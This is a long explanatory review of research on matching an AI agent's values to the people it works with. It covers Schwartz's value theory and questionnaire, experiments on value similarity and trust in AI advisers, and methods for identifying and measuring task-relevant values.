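# Matching an AI Agent's Values to the People It Works With

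## What does it mean to choose an AI teammate's values?

An AI agent is a software system that can carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom over how it does so. When an agent advises people or works alongside them, its recommendations favour some priorities over others, such as caution over speed, or the rules over a colleague's wish to work differently. Designers set those priorities, sometimes without noticing. Researchers ask whether they should match the priorities of the people the agent works with. They draw on psychology, the study of how people use computers, and AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions.

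Suppose a rescue crew stands outside a damaged building with one person trapped inside. If the crew enters at once, there is a 5% risk that a hidden hazard injures a rescuer. Flying a drone through first would cut the risk to 1%, but the trapped person would wait ten minutes longer. Two AI agents advising the crew agree on these figures. The first treats each percentage point of injury risk removed as worth five minutes of delay, so it would accept up to twenty minutes for the four-point reduction and recommends using the drone. The second treats each point as worth one minute, so it would accept only four minutes and recommends going in at once. The recommendation changes at 2.5 minutes per point. Better data about the building would not resolve the disagreement, because the agents already agree on the facts and differ only in how much delay they would accept to reduce the risk.

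*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) models differences in values by giving a simulated human and a simulated robot each a set of weights, including one on health, so a risk-averse person can end up working with a risk-taking robot.

### Values, goals and preferences

The crew and its agent form a human-agent team, meaning one or more people and one or more AI agents working together on a task, where the agent advises or acts with some autonomy. Engineers generally want the people in such a team to be able to see, predict and direct what the agent does. The agent's priorities matter most for prediction, because a crew leader who knows how it trades risk against time can guess what it will advise.

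A value is a broad, lasting priority, such as security or independence, that guides choices across situations. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that the literature used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The review proposes a separate meaning for each. Values are the most general, a goal forms when a value is applied to a particular context, and a preference is a priority between options, given the person's goals and values.

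One value can therefore produce quite different goals. Security leads the rescue crew to survey the building first, but it might lead a hospital pharmacy to check every dose twice, or a software company to delay a release. Inferring the value from a goal is harder. A crew leader who sends in the drone may care about the crew's safety, or may just want to comply with a regulation. McKinlay and colleagues point out that someone who inspects only the goals will not necessarily see the values behind them.

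*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a digital assistant that answers its user's email. When a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, the assistant politely declines, based on the user's rules and earlier refusals. The user would have agreed, because in a case this severe care for the student outweighs consistency. The assistant's record of past choices was accurate, but it wasn't enough to predict what the user would want in this case. Researchers also often treat preferences as values. The paper cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on value alignment, which found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences in their place.

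### In what sense an agent has values

To say that an agent has a value is to describe a pattern in its advice and actions, without claiming anything about its inner experience. The first rescue agent "values safety" in the sense that, across many decisions, it gives up a good deal of time for small reductions in risk. One decision isn't enough to show this, because an agent that recommends waiting may just have overestimated the hazard. The pattern is clear only if the agent's advice still favors safety when its estimates are held fixed.

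Some researchers would rather not use the word "values" for machines. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in treating values as preferences that people share with one another, and doubts that anyone can codify them clearly enough for a machine to evaluate an action. On this view, a robot can align its goals and principles with a team's, while social values remain with the people who take part in the system or oversee it. Much of the dispute is about vocabulary, because a machine can have an exchange rate between risk and delay under either definition. The doubt about codification is more serious, because a number of minutes per percentage point of risk captures very little of what a rescuer means by safety.

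Even in the behavioural sense, the values designers intend may differ from those users meet. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's distinction between intended values, which designers aim for, embodied values, which they succeed in building in, and realised values, which show up in practice. Designers might give the rescue agent a heavy penalty for risk in order to protect crews. If crews then find it too slow and switch it off, the result in practice could be less safety than before.

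### Schwartz's ten values and the questionnaire

To match an agent to a person, a designer needs a vocabulary that describes both. The usual one comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in life. In *Basic Human Values*, he derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, coordination with others, and the survival of groups. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last value is next to the first.

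| Value | What it aims at | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success that shows competence by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people or resources | Self-enhancement |
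| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows well | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

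Neighbouring values on the circle reflect similar motivations, and a person can usually pursue them together. Someone who seeks personal success (achievement) tends to gain authority as well (power). Values on opposite sides conflict, so seeking success can get in the way of helping others (benevolence). The circle also implies that if a behaviour is most strongly associated with one value, its association with the others should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. For instance, readiness to adopt innovations such as the internet rises with stimulation and its two neighbours, hedonism and self-direction, and falls with security, conformity and tradition.

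Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. People rank the ten values very differently, but the values oppose one another in much the same pattern. Schwartz concedes that no test could settle whether the list is complete, but when researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the survey had missed, the analyses revealed no eleventh basic value.

Some choices about an AI teammate fit directly onto Schwartz's circle of values. An agent that puts rules above individual freedom ranks conformity over self-direction, which is on the opposite side of the circle. The choice between safety and speed is harder to place, because safety belongs under security but speed is not one of Schwartz's values. A rescuer may want to hurry out of benevolence towards the trapped person or for the sake of achievement, and an agent cannot infer which value is behind this from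 the hurry alone.

The Portrait Value Questionnaire (PVQ) turns a person's priorities into numbers. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), Schwartz adapted it for the European Social Survey, a large cross-national poll. Respondents read 21 short portraits of people, two for each value except universalism, the broadest, which has three. One portrait describes a man who wants secure surroundings and avoids danger, and another describes a man who likes to plan his own activities. For each portrait, respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The portraits never mention values as the topic, which keeps the task concrete enough for people with little schooling. The questionnaire takes five or six minutes.

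Scoring has two steps. The analyst codes the answers from 1 to 6 and averages the items for each value. Because some people give high ratings to nearly everything, the analyst then corrects for each person's general level, in the simplest method by subtracting that person's mean across all 21 items:

centred score for a value = mean of that value's items − mean of all items

Suppose one respondent averages 4.8 overall and 5.0 on security, while another averages 3.2 overall and 4.5 on security. The first has the higher raw security score, but centring, which subtracts each person's overall average, gives the first +0.2 and the second +1.3. Security therefore matters more to the second respondent relative to their other values. Schwartz's reason for centring is that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, and these depend on relative importance. The ten centred scores make up the person's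 value profile, and value similarity is how closely an agent's profile resembles it.

A revised version has 57 portraits and divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones, separating, for example, personal from societal security. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave it to 9,590 people in China and found that it measured the 19 values consistently. A general profile like this does not by itself show what someone wants in a particular task.

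### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate trust

One reason to match an agent's profile to its user's is that people may trust it more. Whether that would be good depends on whether the agent deserves the trust, which is a question of its trustworthiness. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions under uncertainty. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) defines trustworthiness as the properties of a system that justify relying on it.

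*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as appropriate when the trustworthiness a person believes an agent to have equals its actual trustworthiness. If the belief is higher, the person over-trusts the agent, and if it is lower, the person under-trusts it. The belief can also be correct by luck. A shopper may trust an honest shop because its website is attractive, though the design is no evidence of honesty. Mehrotra and colleagues reserve the term "warranted trust" for trust caused by actual trustworthiness.

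The equation simplifies trustworthiness by treating it as a single quantity. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues against ranking systems on one scale and separates performance trust (whether a system is reliable and capable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). The two rescue agents perform equally well, so a crew that looked only at their accuracy would have no basis for choosing between them.

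Trust also differs from reliance, which is what people do with advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They note that someone might trust a system highly because it aligns with them, without properly assessing its recommendations. This is the main worry with value matching, because sharing a person's ranking of safety and speed doesn't make the agent any better at estimating the hazard.

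Conversely, an agent can earn its user's trust and work well in the team while pursuing outcomes the user would reject, as Hegemann and colleagues observe. They therefore measure perceived value alignment separately from trust. Their scale covers whether the agent seems to understand what matters to the user and to act accordingly. They can measure only perceived alignment because users see an agent's behaviour but not its internal objectives.

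### What trustworthy AI requires beyond the user

So far, only the user has judged the agent. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets a wider standard, under which trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. All three are necessary and none is sufficient alone, according to the guidelines' summary reproduced on The IT Law Wiki.

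The guidelines turn this into seven requirements, two of which bear directly on choosing a profile. Human agency and oversight means that AI systems should help people make informed decisions and that people should keep proper control. An agent that silently decides how much delay to accept to reduce risk fits badly with this requirement, even if its decision suits the crew. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness means that systems should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to all. A hiring agent that faithfully copied a manager's prejudice would match its user closely but fail this requirement. The other five requirements are technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

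Value sensitive design is an older method for bringing such concerns into engineering. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it at the University of Washington starting in the late 1980s. Designers identify the people a technology affects, including those who never use it, and ask which values are at stake for them. They study those people's needs and practices, examine how technical features support or hinder the values, and repeat the process as the design changes. Critics object that the method defines a value so loosely, as roughly whatever people consider important in life, that it can confuse preferences with moral values.

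### The designer's four options

An agent could report the ten minutes and the four percentage points and let the crew decide whether safety or speed matters more. That works when the agent is giving advice and the crew has time to deliberate. But when the agent controls the drone, it puts either safety or speed first whenever it sends the drone or holds it back, so the designer has to decide where that ranking comes from.

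The simplest source of values is a fixed default for everyone. A manufacturer might ship the rescue agent set at three minutes per percentage point, which makes the drone worth twelve minutes and produces advice to wait. Every crew can then learn what to expect, but crews with other priorities will regularly want to overrule the advice.

Alternatively, the designer can match the profile in advance. The crew leader fills in a questionnaire before the first mission, and the agent starts from the answers. Converting the scores into minutes is difficult, because a security score of +1.3 does not correspond to any particular number of minutes.

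An agent can also learn the profile during the work. If the leader overrules the advice and goes straight in, the agent can infer that this leader treats a point of risk as worth less than 2.5 minutes. Later choices narrow the range. The inference fails if the leader went in for another reason, such as hearing a voice that the agent's sensors missed.

When several people share an agent, the designer may need a compromise among them. If the leader's rate is five minutes per point and the medic's is one, a plain average gives three, and the crew waits. If the medic's view counts three times as much as the leader's, the average drops to two, and the crew goes in. Changing the aggregation rule, which turns differing priorities into one decision, changes the outcome here even though nobody's values have changed.

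Designers can combine these options and often have to. An agent that learns still needs a default for its first decision, and one that learns from a crew also needs a rule for combining the crew members' values.

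## Do people trust an agent more when it shares their values?

The case for matching an agent's values to its user's starts from research on trust between people, especially trust in institutions whose work outsiders cannot check. Hardly anyone can test whether a pesticide is safe, for example, so people rely on regulators and manufacturers. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) proposed that people trust those who seem to share their salient values, meaning the values that matter for the issue at hand. A resident who puts safety above cost may trust a nuclear regulator who seems to do the same, even if they differ about religion and tradition.

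Siegrist and colleagues define social trust as a willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing a technology, medicine or another area of public safety. They surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted a causal model in which shared values produce trust, and trust makes people see larger benefits and smaller risks. But this fit doesn't establish the direction of causation. For example, liking nuclear power may lead a student to feel close to the people who run it.

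### Five agents and a hostage

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, applied the idea to AI agents. Their 89 participants, aged 22 to 32 and recruited through university mailing lists, completed Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. The researchers then ranked each person's ten values and built five agents for that person. The first agent promoted the person's top two values, the second promoted the next two, and so on down to the bottom two. If similar values produce trust, trust should fall from each agent to the next.

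Participants then had to decide how to rescue a hostage from a building in a marketplace. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so none had better information than the others. The agents differed only in a few additional sentences. For someone who ranked security and self-direction highest, one agent advised following protocol and handing the kidnapper to the police, then added that the choice of equipment was up to the participant. The agents appeared one at a time in random order. After each one, participants answered questions from Siegrist and colleagues' questionnaire about how similar its values seemed to their own, as well as questions about how much they trusted it. At the end they chose one agent to take into the building.

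Participants gave higher trust ratings to agents whose values seemed closer to their own. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.46. This means that in a random pair of ratings, ignoring ties, the agent that seemed more similar was also the more trusted one about 73% of the time. In a simple regression, perceived similarity accounted for 31% of the variation in trust (R² = 0.308), but predictions were typically off by about one point on a five-point scale. The link was somewhat stronger for benevolence, the belief that the agent means well (0.47), than for willingness (0.37), which is closer to depending on the agent.

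More than 72% of participants chose the agent they had rated highest on similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned shared values, and one wrote that the agent "thinks the same way as me". Another 23% said they picked an agent because its advice seemed balanced.

### Why the closest match did not seem the closest

The agent that promoted a participant's top two values was supposed to seem the most similar to them, but participants gave higher similarity ratings to the agent with their third and fourth values and to the one with their fifth and sixth. Because the manipulation had failed, Mehrotra and colleagues dropped the five agent categories from the analysis. This left only a relation between how similar participants thought an agent was to them and how much they trusted it. The experiment therefore does not show that people will trust an agent more if it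 is built from their questionnaire answers.

The researchers suspect that the rescue changed which values mattered. Among participants who found the second agent more similar to themselves than the first, the first agent had most often promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement, while the second had most often promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. Security is clearly more relevant than universalism to entering a building that may contain explosives. The questionnaire covers life in general, so it could not have measured such a change.

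This explanation came after the fact, from participants selected because the manipulation had failed for them, so it still needs to be tested separately. It does fit the original theory well, because Siegrist and colleagues tied trust to *salient* values, and a general ranking of ten values doesn't measure salience.

Participants may also have read a different value into an agent's sentences than the researchers intended. The researchers themselves needed three rounds of revision to settle each text. For example, "follow social orders & protocols", from the sample advice for security and self-direction, could just as well express conformity. A third possibility is that people are inconsistent about their values from one occasion to the next.

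In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people from the US and UK completed the 21-item questionnaire and then received AI advice on dilemmas that set opposing values against each other, such as benevolence against achievement. To check the wording, the researchers used a reply only if annotators could identify both its recommendation and its underlying value at least 85% of the time, and if annotators who held the value did about as well as those who did not. The study varied the recommendation and the justification separately, so an adviser could recommend what the user would choose while giving reasons based on values the user ranks low. In the hostage study, the values and the advice varied together, so nobody could tell which one a participant was responding to.

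### Two ratings from the same person

Even the correlation in the hostage study needs careful interpretation, because each participant gave both ratings within a minute or so of each other. A participant who liked an agent's advice for any reason, including its tone, may have rated it higher on both scales. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation could come from people judging the suggestions consistently.

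The analysis also pools 436 ratings from only 89 people. Suppose one participant gives all five agents a 4 for both similarity and trust, while another gives them all a 2 for both. Neither has distinguished between the agents, yet their ten pairs of ratings correlate perfectly. Some of the reported correlation could reflect this difference between generous and severe raters. Centring each person's ratings on their own average, as in scoring the values questionnaire, would remove this difference and show whether people trusted an agent more than usual when they found it more similar than usual. A simple regression does not do this, and it also treats five answers from one person as if they came from five people, which makes its p-values unreliable.

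People's choice of agent is better evidence on this point because it compares agents within one person's ratings. People chose their top-rated agent 72% of the time, whereas choosing at random among five would give about 20%, or slightly more if several tied. This doesn't establish whether similarity led to trust or an appealing agent came to seem similar.

*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of language model agents, each prompted with one Schwartz value, talked and rated each other. In English conversations about choosing housing, the average trust score was 4.5 between agents with identical values and 2.1 between agents with dissimilar values. The models had nothing to lose by trusting a partner, and they may have reproduced what people write about similarity and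 trust. A person filling in a questionnaire can draw on the same assumptions, which is another reason for caution about rating scales.

### Showing people how similar an adviser is

To find out whether similarity causes trust, researchers have to control similarity. *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025) reports two experiments in China that took a step toward this. In the first, 145 people read statements on social issues from two advisers, one conservative and one open. Half the participants believed the advisers were AI systems, and half believed they were human. Participants said which adviser was closer to their own views. Then, for dilemmas in finance, healthcare and human resources, they rated how willing they would be to seek each adviser's advice and chose whose advice they would adopt.

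The first experiment only measured similarity, which depended on the views participants already held. If most of these 18- to 27-year-olds leaned towards the open adviser, a general liking for open-minded advisers would look the same as a preference for similar ones. The second experiment, with 116 people, removes this problem because the similar adviser held different values for different people. Participants completed the Schwartz questionnaire and saw charts comparing their own profile with those of two advisers, one close to it and one far from it.

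The table gives the preference for the more similar adviser as Cohen's d, which here is the average preference divided by its standard deviation across participants. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

| Preference for the similar adviser | AI advisers | Human advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, seeking advice | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 1, adopting advice | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Experiment 2, seeking advice | 0.92 | 1.00 |
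| Experiment 2, adopting advice | 1.63 | 1.60 |

These effects are large, but participants had never seen either adviser at work and knew only the one fact about each that the chart gave them. In practice, an adviser's accuracy, manner and past mistakes would also influence the choice. The scenarios were imaginary, so participants faced no consequences from the advice they said they would take. The second experiment does show that information about similarity is enough to change which adviser people choose when they believe it and know little else.

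Li and Xu also divided the dilemmas in the second experiment into factual judgements and value judgements. On value judgements, the preference for the similar adviser was weaker when the advisers were AI systems than when they were human. On factual judgements, the preference did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers. The evidence for this pattern is stronger for adopting advice (p = 0.006) than for seeking it (p = 0.053). For seeking advice, the data were about equally likely with or without the pattern. Li and Xu suggest that a question about values reminds people that a machine has no genuine values, though they did not measure whether participants thought this.

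Designers may care more about the result for factual questions. Averaged over AI and human advisers, the preference for the similar adviser was not significantly weaker on factual questions than on questions of value. People might reasonably suspect that an adviser with different priorities would select facts to suit those priorities, but they might also be mistaking similarity for a sign of competence.

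### Sharing a moral judgement

Researchers can also control similarity by having the machine agree or disagree with the participant about a particular decision. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2020), in *Trust in Autonomous Cars*, did this with versions of the trolley problem. A self-driving car is about to hit five people and can avoid them only by swerving into one. The utilitarian choice is to swerve, because it saves more lives. The deontological choice is to keep going, on the principle that one must not deliberately harm someone. Participants said which choice they preferred, then read about a car that made the same choice or the opposite one, and rated their trust in it.

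Yokoi summarises six such experiments in a Japanese doctoral thesis, *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討* (roughly, "What determines trust in self-driving cars"). Five are about cars, and one is about an AI system that decides which hospital patients to treat first.

| Participants | The choice | Effect of agreement on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 128 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit one | Higher trust |
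| 71 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit a woman and baby | No clear effect |
| 196 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit a woman and baby | No clear effect |
| 270 students | Hit two people, or swerve and hit one | Higher trust |
| 605 graduates | Treat one patient already in hospital, or two who arrive later | Higher trust |
| 609 graduates | Repeat of the woman-and-baby experiments | Higher trust |

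The repeat with 609 people, which Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021) published in a second paper also called *Trust in autonomous cars*, found that people trusted a car more when it shared their judgement, whether or not that judgement was utilitarian. The first three experiments had found this effect only for utilitarian judgements. The repeat was more than three times the size of either study it repeated, so the earlier null results were probably due in part to small samples. Even when the car shared their judgement, participants trusted it less than a human driver. They thought it could not feel sympathy for the victims, and this lowered their trust in it.

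These experiments provide better evidence of causation than the hostage study, because the researchers decided whether the car would agree with the participant. Participants' preferences also changed with the dilemma. About 80% preferred the utilitarian choice when it meant swerving into one person, but between 60% and 80% preferred the deontological choice when the car would have to swerve into a woman and a baby. A car that had learned a driver's preference from one of these dilemmas would therefore often get the other wrong. Yokoi adds that none of the experiments compared moral agreement with safety or driving accuracy, so we don't know how much agreement would affect trust in a real car.

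### When agreement is not enough

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system that recommends what to do in an ethical dilemma. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments on such advisers with a total of 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK judged two dilemmas themselves and then read a recommendation on each from either a human or an AI adviser. One dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find the people hiding with it. Another was whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one.

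Agreement with the advice was the strongest predictor of trust, as the case for matching would suggest. But when the researchers adjusted statistically for how far each participant agreed, people trusted advisers less if they recommended sacrificing someone. This was true even in dilemmas like the one about the gas, where 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice and the raw ratings showed more trust in the utilitarian adviser. It seems that a person can want the utilitarian outcome and still be wary of an adviser who recommends it, perhaps because the recommendation is also a clue to how the adviser might treat them.

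A second experiment, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about impartial generosity, such as whether to donate to an effective malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at one's son's school. In these dilemmas, participants again trusted the utilitarian adviser less, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for agreement with the advice, so it mostly reflected disagreement. In the dilemmas about sacrifice, the difference remained after the adjustment, and it was larger for human advisers than for AI ones. Myers and Everett link this to expectations, because participants were more surprised when an AI system gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did.

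Participants also trusted AI advisers less than human ones at the start, even when their advice was word for word the same. Participants who agreed with an AI adviser expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human who had said the same thing. People seem to treat a single shared judgement as weaker evidence of shared values when it comes from a machine, so an agent may need a longer record of agreement before its user concludes that they share values.

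### From human partners to machines

Designers could draw on decades of research on human teams if people trusted machines in much the way they trust one another. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared a human partner with an artificial one that performed equally well. Trust shown in behaviour, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty, differed by only 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 0.16 lower for agents to 0.12 higher). Trust reported in questionnaires was 0.11 standard deviations lower for agents, with an interval that just reached zero. The questionnaire results also varied widely between studies, so the gap may be real in some areas, and moral advice could easily be one of them.

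People might trust a colleague and a machine equally but for different reasons, though, such as the colleague's character and the machine's reliability. The meta-analysis does not test value similarity, but its other results suggest that shared values could matter less with a machine. People attributed less capacity for intentional action to agents than to humans, by 0.71 standard deviations, and less responsibility for outcomes, by 0.51. Someone who doubts that an agent acts intentionally has less reason to care whether it shares their values. That would fit the weaker effect that Li and Xu found for AI advisers on value judgements.

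Some of this gap may come from how researchers study it. In experiments where people imagined an interaction, Zhou and colleagues found that they assigned agents 0.63 standard deviations less responsibility than humans. In the three laboratory studies with real-time interaction, the difference was 0.19 and not statistically significant. Agents were also rated much lower than humans on rapport, empathy and similar qualities when people imagined the interaction, but not when they actually interacted. Li and Xu, Yokoi and Nakayachi, and Myers and Everett all used written scenarios, so the differences they report between humans and machines could be smaller in real interactions.

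### Tests with working language models

Recent experiments use a real language model instead of an imagined adviser, although most vary opinions or politics rather than a full value profile. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants placed more trust in models that shared their opinions and rated them as warmer, more persuasive and more competent. The higher competence ratings suggest that people sometimes take agreement as a sign of skill. Having a similar personality had a much weaker effect, partly in the opposite direction. Introverts rated the introverted model lower than extroverts did.

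Value similarity is harder to isolate in real systems. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes two studies with left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checking chatbots, each restricted to particular web sources. Most people recognised which way a bot leaned, but their ratings of political distance overlapped considerably between bots that shared their leaning and bots that did not. If one rating of each kind is drawn at random, the bot with the opposing leaning is rated more distant only 29 percentage points more often than the bot with the shared leaning. The left-leaning bot also labelled more true headlines correctly (88% to 91%, against 80% to 86% for the right-leaning bot), so a conservative user matched to the right-leaning bot would have received somewhat worse advice.

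A perceived mismatch can also do harm, because distrust can keep people from accepting a correction even when the agent is right. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot was less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

People may not act on the trust they report. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer at $300. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI system when the advice was altruistic. Yet the advice shifted their judgements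 by about the same amount under either label.

In a follow-up, 490 people first asked their own questions of a working version of GPT-4o that researchers had instructed to give either useful or useless advice. The useless advice included interpretive dance and potted plants as a way of dealing with lazy colleagues. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33. They then read text prepared in advance, presented as the system's advice on a dilemma they had already judged. Their judgements moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the direction of the advice affected both groups about equally.

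## Which of a person's values matter for a given task, and how can they be measured?

The Schwartz questionnaire ranks a person's values for life in general, but only a few of them matter for a given task. A designer who knows that a rescuer ranks tradition highly can infer almost nothing from it about whether to send in a drone. The ranking can also change with the setting. For example, someone who usually puts freedom above safety may have put safety first during the Covid-19 pandemic. This may be why, in the hostage experiment, the agent built from a participant's top two values did not seem to the participant to be the most similar to them.

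Some requests involve no choice between values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) gives annotators a way to sort users' questions by whether the answer depends on values. If a rescuer asks how long the drone's battery will last, the answer depends only on facts, and an agent that understated the battery life because its user ranks security highly would be wrong. If the rescuer asks for help wording an order to withdraw, someone has already made the value choice and only the phrasing is left. A profile of the rescuer's values matters when the rescuer asks whether to wait for the drone.

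A designer who considers only the values specific to a task can miss others that matter to the people doing it. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), people who used language models for research named scientific integrity and reliability, which are specific to that work. They also named sustainability, human care and respect, which they wanted to uphold everywhere.

### Finding the values in a task

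*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for listing the values relevant to one context. A few annotators read opinions written by people affected by an issue and name the values behind each one, while software chooses what they read next. The researchers tried this on 59,461 Dutch opinions about lifting Covid-19 restrictions and 3,221 about a municipality's energy policy. One person who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors, for example, wrote that loneliness was killing more people than the virus. The opinions came from public consultations in which people chose between policies and could explain their choices.

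Nobody can read 59,461 opinions closely, so the software is designed to avoid repetition. It turns each opinion into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each unread opinion, it then measures the distance to the nearest opinion that someone in the group has seen or value that the annotator has written down. The software shows the annotator the opinion with the largest distance. For example, it would choose an opinion at a distance of 0.6 over one at 0.2, because the closer one would probably repeat something already covered.

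Each annotator works alone at first. After reading an opinion, they can add a value, with a name and keywords, or revise an existing one. They stop when several new opinions in a row have led to no changes. The group then pools its lists, and the software presents the two most similar values. The annotators merge them, reword them or keep them separate, then go on to the next pair. Finally, they write a defining goal for each remaining value, stating what a person who holds it wants in this context. One of the Covid-19 values was "mental health", with the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress, and the goal of protecting one's emotional and psychological well-being.

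Two groups of three annotators each produced one list of values for each context. A list took about three hours per person, or nine hours of work, which is little for an agent that many people will use. Two policy experts later judged the new values more useful than Schwartz's ten values for decisions in the context they came from. Online workers who labelled sample opinions also found the new values in more of them, and agreed more often about which value applied. However, agreement was low with every list, and the workers found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy ones.

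The two groups' lists for the same context overlapped but were not identical. One group wrote "economic prosperity" where the other wrote "economic security". This difference could matter a good deal for an agent, because pursuing prosperity can justify risks that pursuing security would rule out. The annotators were all highly educated people aged 20 to 35 living in the Netherlands, and others might have read different values into the same opinions. The choice of texts also matters. A rescue agent's designer would learn more from crews' debriefings than from public comments about rescues, but neither would show what the trapped people wanted.

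Axies produces a list of values relevant to the task, but it doesn't measure how a particular crew leader ranks them. To learn that, a designer has to rely on what the leader says, what they choose or how they react to the agent.

### What people say they value

*Values in the Wild* (2025), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, found that people stated no values explicitly in 54.9% of them. A designer who wants stated values will usually have to ask for them, and the answers are comparable only if the questions work the same way for everyone.

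Value scores are hard to compare across countries. Suppose a translation makes one of the two security portraits in the 21-item questionnaire sound more attractive, so that everyone who answers in that language rates it one point higher. Their average for security rises by half a point and their overall average by about 0.05, so their centred security score, which is the difference between the two, rises by about 0.45. An agent matched to these scores would be more cautious with speakers of that language, even though they care no more about security than anyone else.

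Statisticians test for such problems by checking measurement invariance, which has three levels. Configural invariance means the same items group together under the same values in each country. Metric invariance means each item is tied equally closely to its value in every country, so researchers can compare how values relate to other things, such as behaviour. Scalar invariance adds that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever country they are from. Researchers can safely compare average scores between countries only if scalar invariance holds.

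The 21-item questionnaire fell short of this in the European Social Survey. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, researchers could separate only seven values because some neighbouring values merged, and those seven reached metric but not scalar invariance. The newer questionnaires, which measure 19 narrower values, do better. In *The cross national invariance properties of a new scale*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) tested one of them in eight countries and found scalar invariance for ten values across nearly all of the countries. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch gave the revised version to 53,472 people in 32 languages, and it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Reliability is weaker than scalar invariance, because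 a questionnaire can be consistent within each country and still shift everyone's answers in one of them.

Researchers disagree about how much failed invariance tests matter. Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that such failures are inconclusive and have little consequence for research on values. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023) that several of their arguments were conceptually and statistically wrong. For a designer, the risk depends on the team. If everyone in a crew answers in the same language and has a similar background, a badly translated portrait shifts all their scores together, so the differences between them remain. In a mixed crew, the bad translation could look like a disagreement about safety.

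### What people choose

Choices show what someone does when values conflict, not just what they say they would do on a questionnaire. But different values can lead to the same behaviour, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out. Someone has to specify which values each option promotes before inferring anything from a choice. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) proposes that software also interpret people's written reasons for their choices, with human help when the evidence conflicts.

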